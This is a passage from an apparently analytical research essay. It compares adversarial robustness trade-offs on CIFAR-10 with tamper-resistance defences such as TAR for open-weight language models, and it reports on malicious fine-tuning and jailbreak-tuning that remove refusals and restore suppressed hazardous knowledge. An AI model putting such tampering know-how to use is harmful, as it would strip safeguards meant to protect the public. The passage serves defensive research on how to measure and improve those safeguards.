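Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses only the weak values is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong value, so a classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time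 with or without the attack.

Combining the strong value with the weak ones doesn't avoid the problem. On clean inputs, they disagree about 5% of the time, because the strong value is wrong. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak values in at least four out of five of these disagreements. Under attack, they disagree 95% of the time, because the weak values are wrong. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it still follows the weak values at least four times out of five. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of inputs.

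In general, if the strong value is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error on clean inputs is $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit is 19 times the clean error:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

More data can't help here, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

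### Whether more data helps with real pictures

The example proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. It works because the attacker can make the weak values of one class look just like those of the other. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10 are too far apart for an attacker to turn a training picture of one class into a training picture of another. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports their view that the trade-off may come from current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues partly anticipated this reply, arguing that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse and that robust training stops them from using.

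More data might help if training is the problem, but early experiments were discouraging. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on few pictures sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the attacked pictures acted as additional examples. With more pictures, the robust networks were less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary ones. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that additional data can widen this gap, and cites experiments in which more data lowered the clean accuracy of robust models.

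Later results on a much larger scale are more encouraging. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which trained on 300 million generated pictures, has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, over six points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues. However, ordinary networks have improved too. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The gaps in this table are in percentage points:

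| Dataset and limit on changes | Gap to best ordinary model, all robust models | Gap to best ordinary model, ten most robust | Gap to ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per value | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per value | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 per value | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much ordinary performance robust models lose, since the best ordinary models often have a different design. But about half of the comparisons in that column use a related design instead of the same one, so the figures are approximate.

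In all four rows, the ten most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. They would lose more if robustness simply traded off against clean accuracy. With a fixed network and dataset, training against a stronger attack usually lowers clean accuracy, but better data and larger networks can raise clean and robust accuracy together. CIFAR-100 has the largest gap, perhaps partly because it has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

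### What TAR costs

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one they were suppressing. TAR lowered this score by 12.6 points for biology, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for computer security, an average of 10.6. They also varied $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the weight of the tamper-resistance loss, for biology. Adding general accuracy to their earlier comparison of TAR's parts shows where the cost arises:

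| Version | General accuracy | Average biology accuracy after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial phase only | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| Full TAR, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=4$ | 54.7% | 35.2% |

Compared with no defence, a weight of 1 lowered post-attack accuracy by 30.6 points and general accuracy by 4.8. Raising the weight to 4 lowered general accuracy by another 7.8 points but post-attack accuracy by only another 4.7. Tamirisa and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image models.

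Much of the drop in general accuracy, though, comes from the initial safeguard rather than from the training that makes the model resistant. The adversarial phase alone resisted attacks as well as full TAR did and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. The initial safeguard alone lowered it by 7.6 points and gave little resistance. A gentler initial safeguard might hide the knowledge with a smaller drop. With a weight of 1, full TAR had higher general accuracy than the initial safeguard alone, probably because the retain loss repaired some of the damage. These comparisons are between single trained models, so small differences may not be reliable.

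### Shared knowledge or general damage

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier loses accuracy because it has to give up useful features that an attacker can reverse. An attacker who changes the weights doesn't touch the inputs, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to TAR. A more natural explanation is that forbidden and permitted subjects share knowledge. A vaccine researcher and someone building a biological weapon both need to know how viruses enter cells, so suppressing that knowledge to stop the weapon builder also affects the researcher.

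Shared knowledge probably accounts for some of TAR's loss in general performance, but several results suggest it isn't the main cause. The general score already leaves out subjects related to the forbidden one. TAR also nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the school mathematics problems that Qi and colleagues tried, which have very little to do with biological weapons. Two other unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, suppressed the same biology before an attack while lowering the general score by less than two points, although fine-tuning easily undid them.

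The performance loss in the refusal version of TAR is even harder to explain by shared knowledge, because this version doesn't suppress any subject. After Tamirisa and colleagues gave it 100 extra steps of ordinary training to improve its general ability, it scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by another language model, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary chat model.

The drop in ordinary performance may instead come from how TAR resists attacks. Its outer loop rewards weights that give nearly uniform predictions after fine-tuning on biology text. Biology text shares its grammar and most of its vocabulary with other text, so making the model fail on biology could easily damage its general performance. In support of this, Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR's biology accuracy stays low after an attack, its general accuracy is low too. Models trained with many of the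 other unlearning methods kept their general accuracy after attacks but no longer suppressed biology knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because they think the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. But they acknowledge that ordinary users could also ruin their models if their training data included some text on the forbidden subject. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might have trouble keeping all such text out.

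Measuring TAR's accuracy loss in each subject could distinguish the two explanations. If shared knowledge were the main cause, accuracy should fall most in medicine and other subjects close to biology, and hardly at all in law or history. General damage would lower accuracy in all of them.

If general damage is the main cause of the loss in ordinary performance, better training could reduce that loss, as it might for images if Yang and colleagues are right. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked the forbidden knowledge but showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities, so a model can be ignorant of one subject and still be good at others.

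Hossain and colleagues found that how much general ability a model loses also depends on the defence's settings. When they tuned Booster and a version of TAR on three models each, the loss shrank in five of the six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, it fell from 14 points to 8. But even the tuned versions didn't stop the full-strength attack. Two other defences, T-Vaccine and CTRL, lowered the general scores of two Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the models still became very harmful after malicious fine-tuning.

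### How robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since the work of Mądry and colleagues. Huang (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, traces the first 17 of these, which researchers gained without extra data by improving the training method and the design of the network. The scores below are under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attack in the original paper:

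| Main change | Additional pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 44.0% |
| TRADES | None | 53.1% |
| Early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | None | 53.4% |
| Altered and recombined training pictures | None | 60.1% |
| Redesigned network (Huang) | None | 61.1% |
| Better generated pictures (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 50 million | 70.7% |
| More generated pictures and computation | 300 million | 73.7% |

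Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust training may need more data than ordinary training. The last two rows fit this, though those networks also used more computation. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence because it added generated pictures while keeping the number of training steps fixed. The added pictures also eliminated robust overfitting.

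The network in the last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. Worse pictures increase both $B$ and $E$, so even an unlimited number of them can't make up for their poor quality.

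The formula suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for the data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues then used the same computation to train a network less than a third the size on more data. It scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network. With more computation, they reached 73.7%.

Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. The prediction is uncertain because it goes so far beyond the data, but it suggests that scaling up current methods is very unlikely to solve the problem.

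Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong, to see where a limit of 90% might come from. Their average accuracy on the whole test was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other pictures right. The original label no longer seemed to fit 727 of the pictures. With those removed, the network scored 79.5% and people averaged 96.5%. The study is too small to establish an exact limit, but it suggests that some of the remaining errors come from faults in the test.

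### The current record

RobustBench still ranks the 73.7% network first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard for the same limit on input changes date from 2024 or earlier. The record has therefore stood for about two years. On CIFAR-100, the best score is still the 42.7% that Wang and colleagues reached in 2023.

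MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to the 73.7% network, would hold the CIFAR-10 record at 75.3% if models were ranked by AutoAttack alone. But when testers replaced that operation with a smooth approximation to compute the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done for defences that mask gradients, accuracy fell to 73.1%, so the addition had made the network slightly less robust. The same test lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-100 score from 44.8% to 42.3%.

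### Whether tamper resistance should improve in the same way

Researchers working on CIFAR-10 shared a fixed test, so they could tell that a rise from 71% to 74% was real progress. But Hossain and colleagues point out that developers of different tamper-resistance defences used different attacks and measures. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in independent tests the best defences withstood several hundred. TamperBench may provide a common test for refusals, but results on suppressed knowledge remain hard to compare.

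The limit on how much an attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image has also stayed fixed, however much computation the defender uses, so more computation mostly helps the defender. With open weights, cheaper computation helps both sides, because the attacker can train for longer too.

A robust accuracy of 73.7% can be compared with a rough ceiling, either 100% or the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. For tamper resistance, the ceiling is the cost of getting an equally capable model another way. That cost falls as computation gets cheaper and better unprotected models appear, so a safeguard can lose its value even if nobody finds a better attack on it.

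Model size also affects the two problems differently. A larger image network has more capacity to become robust, while the attacker's limits stay the same. A larger language model may be easier to protect without damaging its other abilities, but it usually also has more dangerous knowledge, and it may need fewer examples to recover that knowledge or learn what is missing.

There is no sign in the few results on larger models that size makes tampering harder. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune undefended models on 64 harmful examples. The harmfulness score reached 0.86 for the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version. For Llama-3 chat models, it reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion. Under the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen3 models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. The score also reflects how specific and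 convincing the answers are, so higher scores don't necessarily mean the larger models were easier to retrain.

None of those models had a tamper-resistance defence, so the experiment can't show whether a defence works better on a larger model. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end processors to train TAR on a model with 8 billion weights, and say that larger models would need a more efficient method. Their comparison of simulated attacks of different lengths is the closest thing to a scaling law for tamper resistance, but it covers only one model.

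Researchers could run a fuller study on small models by applying the same defence to models of several sizes, with several amounts of simulated fine-tuning for each. They could then find the attack that restores the suppressed subject with the least computation. The useful measure would be the ratio of that computation to what the same attack needs on an undefended model of the same size. If this ratio kept rising as the defender used more computation, without a growing loss of general accuracy, there would be good reason to expect progress like that on CIFAR-10. If it levelled off after a few hundred simulated steps, larger training runs would mostly waste money.
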